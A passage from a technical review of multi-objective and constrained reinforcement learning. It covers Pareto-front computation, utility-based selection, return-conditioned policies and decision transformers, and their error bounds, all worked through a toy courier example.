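The linear programme also gives each threshold a dual value, which is the marginal gain in delivery from relaxing it. Allowing another 0.1 expected collisions would raise n by 0.2 and delivery by 0.12, so the dual value is 1.2 units of delivery per collision. If this value is used as the weight on collisions and energy has no weight, all of the courier's policies tie. The dual value therefore describes the trade-off at the chosen point but is not enough to recover that point.

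Choosing a policy by thresholds can also yield a dominated one. Suppose the courier may use up to 1 unit of expected energy. In the policy above, replacing each slow action with the third gear raises expected energy from 0.9 to 0.975. Delivery and collisions stay the same, and both limits still hold, so the two policies are equally good solutions to the constrained problem. A second optimisation that minimises the remaining costs among the tied policies rules out the one that uses more energy.

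### Choosing by a utility of the value vector

A curved utility function can select a point between corners of the achievable set without fixed limits on the objectives. Markov policies remain sufficient because the utility here depends only on the expected return vector J(π). Maximizing this utility differs from maximizing the expected utility of the return.

Kubo and colleagues use a smooth version of the Tchebycheff utility. Treat every dimension as a reward to maximise, with costs as negative rewards. Let I_k be at least as large as the best achievable value of J_k, and let ω_k be positive preference weights that sum to 1. The ordinary Tchebycheff utility is −max_k ω_k(I_k − J_k), so maximising it makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible. The smooth version is

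u(J, ω) = −τ log Σ_k exp(ω_k(I_k − J_k) / τ),

which approaches the ordinary one as τ tends to zero.

The best values the courier can achieve for each objective separately are 2 for delivery, 0 for collisions and 0.4 for energy, so the respective shortfalls are 0.6(2 − n), 0.5n and 0.4n. With preference weights of 0.5, 0.36 and 0.14, the weighted shortfalls at n = 1.25 are 0.225 for delivery, 0.225 for collisions and 0.07 for energy. A lower n increases the delivery shortfall and a higher n increases the collision shortfall, so the ordinary Tchebycheff utility selects exactly n = 1.25.

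For finite, discounted problems in which every state is a possible starting state, Kubo and colleagues prove that each preference ω selects exactly one value vector under the smooth utility. This vector is Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal vector is selected by some ω. If all the preference weights stay above a fixed positive level, the selected vector changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights. Stepping through many preferences can therefore cover the Pareto front densely, without the jumps that linear weights cause.

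The algorithm still solves a series of problems with linear weights. In each round, it uses the slopes of u at the current value vector as weights and looks for a better policy, with a penalty for moving far from the previous one. The penalty stops the policy from jumping to a corner. After k rounds, the utility is within a constant times 1/k of its maximum.

In a test with four states, two actions and two rewards, Kubo and colleagues ran three methods with 100 preferences each. Linear weighting reached only the corners of the Pareto front. CAPQL, an earlier method that adds a bonus for random behaviour, also reached points between the corners, but with a bias. The new algorithm covered the front more evenly.

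### Computing the whole Pareto-optimal set

If nobody can state weights, limits or a utility in advance, an algorithm can compute the Pareto-optimal set and the user can then choose from it. Methods for computing this set differ mainly in whether they require the transition probabilities.

Mifrani and Noll assume a known, finite problem with a fixed horizon. Their algorithm first finds one Pareto-optimal deterministic policy by maximising a weighted sum of the objectives, with arbitrary positive weights. It then examines the policy's neighbours, which differ from it only in the action taken in a single state at a single step, and solves a small linear programme to test whether each is Pareto optimal. It repeats this step for every neighbour that passes. This finds every Pareto-optimal corner of the frequency polytope, because a path of Pareto-optimal edges connects any two of them.

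The algorithm was tested on the design of a two-part system, where the aims are low cost and high reliability. With 5 options for each part, there are 625 deterministic policies, of which an average of 12.5 were Pareto-optimal over 100 random cases. With 100 options for each part, there are 100 million policies, of which an average of only 30.7 were Pareto-optimal.

Even these short lists contain repetition. In one case from Mifrani and Noll, ten Pareto-optimal policies have only seven different value vectors. Three of the seven lie halfway between two others, up to rounding, just as "fast, then slow" lies halfway along the courier's segment, so the four corners are enough to describe the front.

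With two rewards, joining neighbouring corners by straight lines gives the whole front. With three or more, the corners alone are not enough, because an edge can be Pareto-optimal when the faces next to it are not. Li and colleagues give an algorithm that also finds the edges and faces, assuming a known, finite, discounted problem in which every state is a possible start. At each Pareto-optimal corner, the algorithm evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from the corner's policy in one state, removes the dominated ones and computes the shape that the remaining policies' values form around the corner. An edge or face belongs to the front if some non-negative combination of the normal vectors of the outer faces that meet there is positive in every dimension.

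The search relies on their theorem that neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action for just one state. Exceptions require an exact coincidence in the rewards or transition probabilities. The courier problem, which has a finite horizon, contains such a coincidence. Its two steps offer identical rewards, so its two corners, "always slow" and "always fast", differ at both steps. A slight change to the rewards at one step would generally turn the segment into a thin parallelogram, whose neighbouring corners differ at only one step.

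Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with a brute-force method on problems with 5 or 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and three rewards. Their algorithm found every face of the true front in all cases, while the brute-force method's running time grew exponentially with the number of actions. Optimistic Linear Support, an established alternative, finds only the corners and has to solve a new weighted problem at each round. Li and colleagues' algorithm solves only one such problem and then evaluates given policies, which takes much less computation. The test problems were tiny, however, and the number of corners can become very large.

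When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn from experience. d’Almeida and Mossé (2026), in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, study methods that learn many policies in a single run and store their values in a table. One difficulty is that two good plans can begin with the same action. In their example, the same first move can lead to a return of (4, 1) or (1, 4), and the agent cannot tell from the next state which plan it is following. They therefore label each plan and use a second table to list the next action and label after each transition.

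The learner may also discard a good plan too early, because a long plan can appear to dominate a short one merely by having had more time to collect rewards. d'Almeida and Mossé prevent this by treating a plan's length as an additional reward dimension during learning. They also estimate immediate rewards separately from returns, and detect cycles to identify which plans can continue forever.

The method was tested on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard grid problem in which a submarine can collect nearby treasures of low value or spend more time reaching better ones. In this version, the submarine returns to the start after each treasure and continues. Non-stationary policies recovered the full Pareto front, while stationary ones recovered only its convex part. Without cycle detection, the stationary policies covered almost none of the front. Removing the length dimension made no difference, because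 the problem already penalises time.

The "full front" here refers to deterministic plans. If a treasure lies in a concave part of this front, choosing randomly between two other treasures, with suitable probabilities, gives a better average in both rewards. A user who cares about expected returns can therefore ignore that treasure, but it matters to a user who wants a particular outcome on every trip.

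Because tables become impractical when there are many states, Kubo and colleagues train a single neural network that takes the state and the preference ω as input, so the user can change the trade-off without retraining. They compared six methods on eight tasks with discrete actions, using eight random seeds. By hypervolume, the network based on their full algorithm had an average rank of 1.75, their simpler variant ranked 3.00, and the other four methods ranked between 3.75 and 4.25. By average utility over many preferences, the full algorithm ranked 3.12 and the next best method 3.38, a difference within the margin of error. On tasks with continuous actions, they tested only the simpler variant because the full update is harder to keep stable there. It tied with an existing method for first by hypervolume among methods that do not learn a model of the environment. Their proofs that each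 preference selects one vector, and that this vector changes smoothly with the preference, apply to exact solutions of finite problems and do not extend to the networks.

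## Policies conditioned on a target return vector

A user can specify the return vector they want from an episode, such as 1.4 units of delivery, no collisions and 0.8 units of energy, instead of setting weights or thresholds. A return-conditioned policy then acts as the behaviour policy β did in episodes with exactly that return vector. A neural network can learn such a policy from recorded episodes, without using a model of the environment or acting in it.

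### Reweighting the behaviour policy

Fix a target return vector R. Let f(R | x) be the probability that the episode ends with return vector R, given that it has reached context x and β picks all remaining actions. Let f(R | x, a) be the same probability when β's next action is a. If returns are continuous, both are densities. The probability that β picks a in context x and the episode then ends with R factors in two ways:

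β(a | x) · f(R | x, a) = f(R | x) · β_R(a | x),

where β_R(a | x) is the probability of a given both x and R. Dividing by f(R | x) gives the return-conditioned policy in the form that Wachi and colleagues use:

β_R(a | x) = β(a | x) · f(R | x, a) / f(R | x).

The ratio is above 1 for actions that raise the chance of reaching the target and below 1 for actions that lower it. Because β picks the later actions in both probabilities, an action that must be followed by particular actions to reach the target gets little weight if β rarely takes them.

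Suppose β goes slow or fast with equal probability at each courier step, and the target is (1.4, 0, 0.8). Reaching the target takes one slow step and one fast step, in either order, without a collision.

| Context | Chance of target if slow | Chance of target if fast | Chance of target under β | Return-conditioned probability of going fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
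| After a slow step | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| After a fast step, no collision | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After a fast step with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

After a collision, the target is unreachable and the formula becomes 0/0. Wachi and colleagues apply the formula only where it is well defined, so an implementation has to specify what to do elsewhere. If the courier goes slow when the formula is undefined, it goes fast exactly once in every episode, and its value vector is (1.4, 0.5, 0.8).

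This policy hits the delivery and energy targets every time, because both depend only on its own actions. It misses the collision target by 0.5 on average. None of the episodes it imitates contained a collision, but half of its own episodes do, because it can copy the actions in those episodes but not the chance outcomes. With a fill that goes fast after a collision, the courier would have n = 1.25 and the value vector (1.55, 0.625, 0.9), which misses all three targets.

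### Decision transformers

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a transformer to predict actions from the desired return, past states and past actions. The method matched or beat the leading model-free offline methods of the time on Atari games, simulated robots and a task that requires remembering a key.

Training starts by computing the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end, at every step of every record. The network receives the sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions, and learns to predict the recorded action. In the version that Wachi and colleagues analyse, the parameters θ minimise the average of −ln p_θ(a_t | x_t, R̂), plus a penalty Φ(θ). With unlimited data, no penalty and a flexible enough network, the minimum is the return-conditioned policy. A squared-error loss, common for continuous actions, instead leads to the average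 of the recorded actions. If half of the matching records steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average action steers into it.

At deployment, the user supplies a target for the whole episode, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. The courier starts with (1.4, 0, 0.8). A slow step leaves (1, 0, 0.6), and a fast step leaves (0.4, 0, 0.2) without a collision or (0.4, −1, 0.2) with one. The last target could be met only by minus one collisions. No record contains such a return-to-go, so the network has to extrapolate.

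*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal decision transformer as a family of policies, one for each target return. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds a target for the total safety cost, so the family has one policy for each pair of targets. A user might ask for a total reward of 80 at a cost of 10. After each step, the program subtracts that step's reward from the first target and its cost from the second. The network outputs a normal distribution over actions instead of a single action, and an extra term in the loss encourages a broad distribution.

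A user who sets targets for both reward and cost can easily ask for a combination that no record achieved. Bayes' rule does not determine what the policy should do in that case, so Liu, Guo and colleagues add training examples for it. For an impossible pair of targets, they find the record with the highest reward among those whose cost is within the target, and add a copy labelled with the impossible pair. The network thus learns to respond to a reward target that is too high with the best safe behaviour in the data.

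The best safe record can also be the luckiest one. In the courier's data, the collision-free episodes with the most delivery have two fast steps and make up 1/16 of all episodes. A network that copied them would always go fast and cause one collision per episode on average. To reduce this risk, Liu, Guo and colleagues filter out records with unusual combinations of reward and cost, and copy records sampled from near the best safe one instead of always copying the best one.

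*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) conditions a policy on a return vector with any number of components. The network takes the current state, the number of steps left and the desired return vector as input, and is trained as a classifier to predict the action. It first trains on episodes from a random policy, then repeatedly collects new episodes and trains on those. Between rounds, the algorithm discards some stored episodes so that the remaining returns come from different parts of the return space. The aim is a single network that can reproduce every deterministic trade-off on the Pareto front.

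### What the policy has to remember

Suppose β is a Markov policy. If an episode reaches state s_t at step t with accrued reward w_t, it ends with return R exactly when the remaining rewards add up to R − w_t. The distribution of these rewards depends only on the state, the step and the next action. The return-conditioned policy therefore depends only on s_t, t and the remaining target R − w_t, so it is an accrued-reward policy.

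Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that adding the accrued reward to the state is enough to keep the target consistent from step to step. If β depends on the history, more of the context can matter. For example, in records from several drivers, earlier actions give a clue to who is driving, and therefore to what usually comes next.

A courier policy conditioned only on the state, the step and the original target would hit that target less often. In half of the matching records the courier goes fast at step 1, and in the other half at step 2. Because the policy's inputs don't include what happened at step 1, it would toss a fair coin at both steps, like the coin-tosser in the background section. Its value vector would be the same as with memory, but only half of its episodes would achieve exactly 1.4.

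### Return coverage and the number of rewards

This method relies on records that match the target, and each added reward dimension can make them rarer. Half of β's episodes deliver exactly 1.4, and a quarter of all episodes do so without a collision. Adding the energy target of 0.8 leaves the share at a quarter, because delivery already determines the energy used. In 1,000 records, these three targets have about 500, 250 and 250 matches.

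How much another dimension reduces the number of matching records therefore depends on how much that return varies once the others are fixed. Suppose the returns vary independently and a tenth of the records come close enough to the target in each. Then 10,000 records contain about 1,000 matches for one reward, 100 for two and 10 for three. A network can learn something from near misses, but it has to generalise further as matches become scarce.

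A longer horizon can have the same effect even with one reward and no randomness in the environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a problem with two first actions. The better one leads to a state where a reward of 1 is available at each step, but β collects it only one time in ten. The worse one leads to a state where β collects a reward of 0.5 half the time. A return of k then has a probability proportional to 0.1^k after the better action and 0.25^k after the worse one, so conditioning on k favours the worse action. Only returns above H/2 are useful targets, because the worse action cannot reach them. β produces each of these returns with probability at most 10^(−H/2), or one in ten billion for H = 20.

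A similar failure occurred in simulation. A point moves around a plane, and the records come from a random walk that drifts towards one corner. A region in the centre gives a reward of 1 per step, and a surrounding ring gives −1. Most walks that reach the centre spend more time in the ring, so high returns are very rare, and neither of the two return-conditioned methods learned to get a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the centre, both methods did well.

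### When the policy reaches its target

In a deterministic environment, return conditioning works exactly. The probability that the return-conditioned policy takes the actions a_1, …, a_H is the product over all steps of

β(a_t | x_t) · f(R | x_t, a_t) / f(R | x_t).

Each action determines the next context, so f(R | x_t, a_t) equals f(R | x_{t+1}), and every numerator cancels the next denominator. The product reduces to

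β(a_1 | x_1) · … · β(a_H | x_H) · f(R | x_{H+1}) / f(R | x_1).

The complete episode x_{H+1} either has return R or does not, so f(R | x_{H+1}) is 1 or 0. The policy can therefore produce only episodes with return R, and J(β_R) = R for any number of rewards.

The cancellation fails when chance events affect the outcome. For the courier, f(R | x_1, fast) is 1/4, but in the next context f is 1/2 if there was no collision and 0 if there was one. The policy's weight for going fast is therefore based partly on good luck that may not occur.

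Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the damage for a single reward between 0 and 1 per step. They assume that β reaches the target return with probability at least α, that each reward and next state match their predicted values with probability at least 1 − ε, and that the policy subtracts received rewards from its target. With a fixed initial state, their theorem gives

R − J(β_R) ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H².

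The factor 1/α appears because rare returns are more likely to be due to luck. If one episode in a hundred contains a surprise and one in a hundred reaches the target, every episode that reaches the target may have done so because of a surprise.

Three one-step examples from the paper show how little randomness it takes. The numbers below use ε = 0.01 and a target of 1.

| Actions and behaviour policy | Return-conditioned policy earns | Best policy earns | Gap to target | Bound on the gap |
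|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, which pays 1 with probability 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Safe action pays 0.99; gamble pays 1 with probability 0.01; β picks each half the time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.02 |
| Good action pays 1 with probability 0.99; bad action pays 1 with probability 0.01; β picks the good one 1% of the time | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.525 |

In the first example, the policy misses the target but has no better option. In the second, only the gamble can return exactly 1, so the policy always gambles, although a target of 0.99 would make it choose the safe action. Changing the target doesn't help in the third, because the only possible returns are 0 and 1. Half of the records with a return of 1 come from the good action, which β rarely took, and half come from the bad action, which rarely returned 1, so the return-conditioned policy chooses each action half the time.

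The same reasoning applies to return vectors if α and ε refer to whole vectors. The original courier has ε = 1/2, α = 1/4 and H = 2, which gives a useless bound of 12. If fast steps caused a collision only 1% of the time, α would be 0.495 and the bound would be about 0.16. The actual error for the target (1.4, 0, 0.8) would be 0.01, the expected number of collisions from one fast step.

### The bias bound for m rewards

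Wachi and colleagues extend the analysis to return vectors that have a density. Under the near-deterministic assumption, with bounded rewards and a β that ignores past rewards, they prove that every component of J(β_R) − R is at most

[2 C̄_R (H² ε + δ) + H² c_R(δ)] / η_R

in absolute value. The constants are:

- η_R = f(R | s_1), the return coverage at the start of the episode. This is now a density, and it must be positive.
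- C_R, the largest value of f(R | x) in any context, and C̄_R, the larger of C_R and 1.
- ε = ε_r + ε_s, which combines the limits on large reward deviations and unexpected next states.
- δ, the tolerated size of ordinary reward noise.
- c_R(δ), the most that f(R | x) can change in any context when each component of the target moves by up to 2δ.

The proof works backwards from the last step. In each context, it takes the largest componentwise gap between the policy's expected remaining reward and the remaining target, and multiplies that gap by f(R | x). The last step contributes at most 2εHC̄_R + 2δC_R, and each earlier step adds at most Hc_R(δ) + 2εHC_R. Their sum is at most the numerator, and dividing by the weight at the start, η_R, gives the bound. Noise at the last step enters directly through δ because no later action can correct it, while noise at earlier steps matters only through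 its effect on the chance of still reaching the target.

The number of rewards m affects the densities, although it does not appear in the formula. Suppose an agent has two steps, and at each step it can set each of m rewards to any value between 0 and 1. Let β choose all of these values independently and uniformly. The total in each dimension then has a triangular density on [0, 2], which is 1 at a total of 1 and 0.2 at a total of 1.8. If δ = 0 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore the slight effect of the surprises on the densities, then C̄_R = 1 and the bound is 0.08/η_R.

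| Number of rewards | Coverage, target 1 in every dimension | Bound | Coverage, target 1.8 in every dimension | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 10 |

Adding reward dimensions does not increase the error bound here for a typical target. For a target that is unusual in every dimension, the bound grows fivefold with each added dimension. With two rewards, it already exceeds 1.8, the largest possible error for this target.

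The bound also requires β's actions to spread the reward vector out in all m dimensions. At the last step, f(R | x) is the density of the final reward vector at the remaining target. Suppose there are finitely many actions, their predicted reward vectors are clearly different, and the noise around each vector is at most δ. Shifting the remaining target by 2δ can then move it from a region of high density to one where the density is at most ε_r, so c_R(δ) is at least η_R − ε_r. When ε_r is small compared with η_R, the term H²c_R(δ)/η_R alone is about H² or more, while no component of the error can exceed H.

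Continuous actions help only if they have enough independent controls. Two controls cannot spread a reward vector over three dimensions, so the final reward vector stays close to a surface. A small shift of the target then again leaves the region of high density. The theorem holds for every m, but it is informative in fewer situations as m grows.

If δ = 0 and there are finitely many actions, some return vectors usually have positive probability, and the density at those vectors is then infinite. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply in that case but that the older theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues does, so they call the two results complementary. The older theorem is the one that applies to the courier problem and to any problem in which the designer counts collisions.

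### From the ideal policy to a trained network

A trained network only approximates β_R. Let θ̂ be the parameters that training finds from n episodes and θ* the parameters that it would find from unlimited data. Wachi and colleagues split the total error into three parts:

J(π_θ̂,R) − R = [J(β_R) − R] + [J(π_θ*,R) − J(β_R)] + [J(π_θ̂,R) − J(π_θ*,R)].

The first part is the bias of conditioning, which the previous bound covers. The second is the bias of the model, which remains if no setting of the parameters reproduces β_R. The third is the sampling error, which comes from having only n episodes. Their full theorem states that every component of

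J(π_θ̂,R) − R − (H²/√n) · F(R)

is, in absolute value, at most the sum of the two bias bounds plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√n. F is a random function of the target, drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero. This means that its values at any finite set of targets follow a joint normal distribution.

The errors are approximately normal because, for large n, θ̂ is approximately normal around θ*, and a small change in the parameters changes J(π_θ,R) approximately linearly. The errors at all targets are therefore approximately linear functions of the same parameter error. If the network responds smoothly to its target, two nearby targets have similar errors, so testing one gives information about the other. Wachi and colleagues use this to justify a search over targets after training. The covariance of the process is an m × m matrix for each pair of targets, so errors in different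 rewards can also be correlated.

Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the sampling error and leaves both biases unchanged. The finite-sample bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues shrinks with the inverse fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. But their bound holds at a given sample size, while the Gaussian process describes the large-sample limit.

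The limit also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, and that this minimum is unique with unlimited data. Wachi and colleagues suggest that adding a tiny penalty on the parameters can enforce uniqueness. The usual penalty on parameter size would not be enough for a typical network, because swapping two hidden units changes neither the network's output nor the penalty.

They bound the model's bias by H²√(ε_P/2), where ε_P is the smallest achievable value of the penalty plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between β_R and the network's policy. This average is over the returns that β produces, but the proof uses it as if it applied to each target separately, even though a network can be accurate on average and wrong about a rare target.

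Suppose a one-step problem has two actions, a with reward 1 and b with reward 0, and β picks a once in a thousand times. The best available network always picks b when the target is 0, but picks either action with equal probability when the target is 1. The divergence for the target 1 is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so its average over β's episodes is about 0.0007, and the stated bound is 0.019. The actual error is 0.5, because the network's expected reward is 0.5 where the return-conditioned policy's is 1. Dividing the average divergence by the probability of the target gives a valid bound of 0.59. The corresponding theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues includes a factor of 1/α for this purpose. Low return coverage therefore harms the trained network as well as the ideal policy, and adding reward dimensions can make both problems worse.

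### Behaviour policies that react to rewards

The bias bound requires that β not depend on past rewards because the proof compares two contexts that differ only in the noise of the last reward. Under this condition, β's later actions have the same distribution in both contexts, so the distribution of the return shifts only by the small difference in noise, and c_R(δ) limits the effect. Without this condition, a difference of 0.001 can change the rest of the episode, for example if a driver slows down whenever the battery reading exceeds 0.6.

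Return-conditioned policies themselves violate the assumption, because they act on the remaining target. Suppose the courier's target is exactly one collision, with no target for delivery or energy. After a fast step without a collision, the courier must go fast again. After a fast step with a collision, it goes fast with probability 1/3. The states and actions are the same in both cases, and only the reward differs.

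In methods that train in rounds, such as that of Reymond and colleagues, return-conditioned policies generate the data from the second round on, so the general bound no longer covers the result unless δ = 0. In that case, the predicted transitions have no reward noise, the proof does not need the assumption, and the bound simplifies to 2C̄_R H²ε/η_R.

Pooling records from several behaviour policies does not cause this problem if none of the policies depends on past rewards. Earlier actions can reveal which policy is acting, but once the states and actions are known, past rewards give no further information about it.

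Selecting records by their returns is riskier. To balance their data, Liu, Guo and colleagues divided the range of reward and cost returns into a grid and kept a fixed number of episodes from each cell. If the courier's records contained equal numbers of each possible return vector, a second fast step would appear to cause a collision with probability 2/3 if the first had caused one and 1/3 if it had not, although the true probability is 1/2 in both cases. This selection is harmless in a deterministic environment because it changes only how often each sequence of actions appears. In a stochastic environment, it also distorts the apparent transition kernel, and the records are no longer independent episodes of any single policy in the real environment.

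### Removing luck and combining episodes

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of luck by changing what the policy conditions on. In the paper's example, one action returns 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 10. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 picks the first action and earns 1 on average.

This method replaces the return with a learned label for the future of the episode. Given the history and the current action, the label must carry no information about the next reward or the next state. The courier's label could be "one fast step" but not "no collisions". A second network predicts the average return for each label, and the policy uses the label with the highest predicted return. The method uses a single reward; with several, the network would predict a value vector, and choosing a label would again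 require weights, limits or a utility function.

Another weakness remains even when outcomes don't depend on luck. Suppose β always takes exactly one slow step and one fast step, in random order. Its records include the result of going slow at step 1 and at step 2, but never both in the same episode. The target (0.8, 0, 0.4) therefore has no coverage, although a planner that worked with single transitions could easily find the policy "always slow" by combining parts of different episodes, which is called stitching.

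Zhou and colleagues prove that return conditioning can fail at stitching even when transitions are deterministic and the data contain every action in every state. For any method that uses only the current state and the remaining target, they construct a problem in which the learned policy's return differs from the optimal return by at least 1/2. Such a method trains on lists of states, returns-to-go and actions, and two problems with different reward functions can produce the same list. They propose learning a model of the environment and a model of β, then training on new episodes simulated with both. If the model of β used only the current state and step, the simulated courier would go slow twice in a quarter of its episodes, and those episodes would cover the missing target.

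Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, achieve stitching without simulation. At each step, a second model estimates the highest return-to-go that β's episodes achieve from the current state, and the policy conditions on this estimate instead of subtracting rewards from an initial target.

The tests used nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots and summed the normalised scores. A simple return-conditioned network scored between 491 and 524, depending on its target, while the two versions of the new method scored 588 and 602. With a decision transformer, the improvement was smaller, from 673 to 688. An existing method that also uses dynamic programming scored 808. Choosing better targets therefore improved scores, but they remained below those of methods that estimate values directly.

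Liu, Yang and colleagues also prove that their ideal policy is at least as good as any policy that subtracts rewards from a fixed target. This can only be true when outcomes are deterministic. In the earlier example with a safe payment of 0.99 and a gamble, the highest return in the data is 1, so their policy would gamble and earn 0.01 on average, while a policy with a fixed target of 0.99 would take the safe payment and earn 0.99.

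The method is also hard to extend to return vectors, which usually have no single highest value. Even if a utility function ranked them, dropping the subtraction would remove the record of what the agent has already used up during the episode. For example, a courier allowed one collision per episode would choose its next target the same way whether or not it had already had one.

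## Is the general m-reward setting needed before a reward and a safety cost?

A problem with one reward and one safety cost does not need the general m-reward setting. Wachi and colleagues could have used m = 2 from the start in all their proofs about this problem. The general setting is needed when a problem has several costs with separate limits, and it helps when the list of objectives may change later.

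### From m rewards to two

With m = 2, the constrained problem has one reward, one safety cost and a single threshold b. For the courier, we could keep delivery and collisions and ignore energy. The possible reward vectors are then (0.4, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Components 2 to m of the reward vector are costs, so calling them "rewards" is misleading. Their sign matters for Pareto dominance but not for return conditioning, because a target return vector specifies a value for each component and the error theorem bounds the deviation from that target in both directions.

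With a fixed horizon H and costs between 0 and 1, replacing each cost c with 1 − c turns the limit J_k ≤ b_k into a requirement that the new total be at least H − b_k. When H = 2, a cap of 0.75 expected collisions becomes a minimum of 1.25 expected collision-free steps. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, uses such minimums to train language models, maximising one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds.

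### One proof for every m

One argument for the general setting is economy, since a single proof covers every m. This is true of the error theorem for return-conditioned policies, and it is easy to check where m could have entered:

- The proof measures error by the largest miss in any component. Each component can miss by at most H, so the largest miss is also at most H.
- It uses the fact that the largest miss of an average is at most the average of the largest misses, which holds in any number of dimensions.
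- Swapping the true kernel for the idealised one costs at most ε_r + ε_s, because the unit cube has volume 1 for every m.
- The bound on the network's bias compares distributions over actions, and these do not involve the number of rewards.

One supporting lemma needs a small repair. Wachi and colleagues give a simpler bound for smooth return densities, meaning that |f(R′ | x) − f(R | x)| ≤ K‖R′ − R‖^ω, where ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any component. Every component of the bias is then at most

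(2(K + 1) / η_R) · [H²(ε + δ^ω) + δ].

The lemma's proof shows that the density at the target is at most K + 1 by integrating over all return vectors within distance 1 of the target. The written proof multiplies by the largest distance in this region, but it should multiply by the region's volume. The region has a side of at least 1 in every dimension, so its volume is at least 1, and the lemma still holds for every m.

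The constants in these bounds can still grow with m. In the previous section's two-step example, the return density is 1 at a target of 1 in every dimension. Moving each component of that target by 0.02 lowers the density to 0.98^m, a drop of 0.02 for one reward and 0.18 for ten. The choice of error measure also matters, because the error in the sum of the m − 1 costs can be m − 1 times the stated bound.

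The general m-reward setting saves only a little work, because a proof for two rewards would have the same steps. The main theorem of Wachi and colleagues, their guarantees for choosing target returns safely, and all their experiments involve one reward and one cost, so the general setting is convenient for them but not necessary.

### Several costs with separate limits

A better reason for going beyond two rewards is that a problem with several costs usually cannot be turned into a problem with one. Suppose the courier must keep expected collisions at or below 0.75 and expected energy at or below 0.9. The collision cap allows n up to 1.5 and the energy cap allows n up to 1.25, so the best choice is n = 1.25, which delivers 1.55.

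To get a single cost, a designer might add collisions and energy and cap the sum at 0.75 + 0.9 = 1.65. The sum is 0.4 + 0.9n, so n can rise to about 1.39. Delivery increases to 1.63, but energy use is about 0.96, which breaks the original energy cap. The combined cap allows this because the courier's collisions are below their own cap, which leaves room in the sum for more energy use.

Reweighting the costs does not solve this. Dividing each cost by its own cap and limiting the sum to 2 gives n = 1.4 and, again, an energy use of 0.96. Limiting the same sum to 1 guarantees that both caps hold, because neither term can be negative, but n then falls to 0.5 and delivery to 1.1.

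Merging costs is harmless when they share a budget. If collisions and energy both cost money and only the total bill matters, the constraint should apply to the total, and separate caps would be a mistake.

A designer can also drop a cap that another cap makes redundant. The courier's expected energy is always 0.4 plus 0.8 times its expected collisions, so the energy cap of 0.9 limits expected collisions to 0.625 and makes the collision cap of 0.75 redundant. Two rewards, delivery and energy, would be enough. But the designer has to know the transition kernel to see this, and with an energy cap of 1.1 the collision cap would be the stricter one.

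Both caps matter once the courier has a second way to go faster. Suppose it can also put on padding, which lets it deliver 1 without any collisions but uses 1 unit of energy. Let x be the expected number of fast steps and y the expected number of padded ones. The value vector is

(0.8 + 0.6(x + y), 0.5x, 0.4 + 0.4x + 0.8y).

With caps of 0.25 collisions and 1 unit of energy, the best choice is x = y = 0.5, and the value vector is (1.4, 0.25, 1). Without the collision cap, the courier would choose x = 1.5 and have 0.75 expected collisions. Without the energy cap, it could use padding at both steps, which would take 2 units of energy.

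A merged cap gives the right maximum delivery if its weights are the dual values of the two caps, which are 0.6 per collision and 0.75 per unit of energy. The merged constraint 0.6J_2 + 0.75J_3 ≤ 0.9 then simplifies to x + y ≤ 1, so the maximum delivery is 1.4, as before. But the courier can also reach 1.4 with one fast step and no padding, which causes 0.5 expected collisions, twice the allowed number. Finding these weights also requires solving the problem with three rewards first.

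### Whether one reward is enough

If a single reward could express every aim, even m = 2 would be unnecessary. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine when a single reward can express a task, which they define as an ordering of all policies from worst to best. A reward function R(s, a) expresses the task if ranking policies by their expected total of R gives the same ordering, with the states, actions, transitions and discount factor unchanged.

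They prove that a single reward can express a multi-objective task only if the task ranks policies by some weighted sum w_1J_1 + … + w_kJ_k. The expected total of any single reward is a linear function of the state-action frequencies. If the ranking depends only on J_1, …, J_k, policies with the same k values must tie, so the single reward must give them the same expected total. A linear function that is constant whenever J_1, …, J_k are must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

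Skalse and Abate compare this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who proved that if a group's expected utility depends only on its members' expected utilities, the group's utility must be a linear combination of theirs. Harsanyi's theorem covers finitely many outcomes and all lotteries over them, while the newer result allows infinitely many outcomes but only the lotteries that policies can produce.

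One of their corollaries covers a constrained ranking, which orders policies that miss a threshold on one reward by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it by a second reward. No single reward gives this ranking except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. The same is true of ranking policies by their worst component, by the number of thresholds they meet, or by one reward with another as a tie-breaker.

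For example, suppose the courier may have at most 0.625 expected collisions, and let p be its probability of going fast at each step. As p rises from 0 to 1, the policy improves until p = 0.625 and then gets worse. The expected total of a single reward is linear in p, so it cannot rise until p = 0.625 and then fall.

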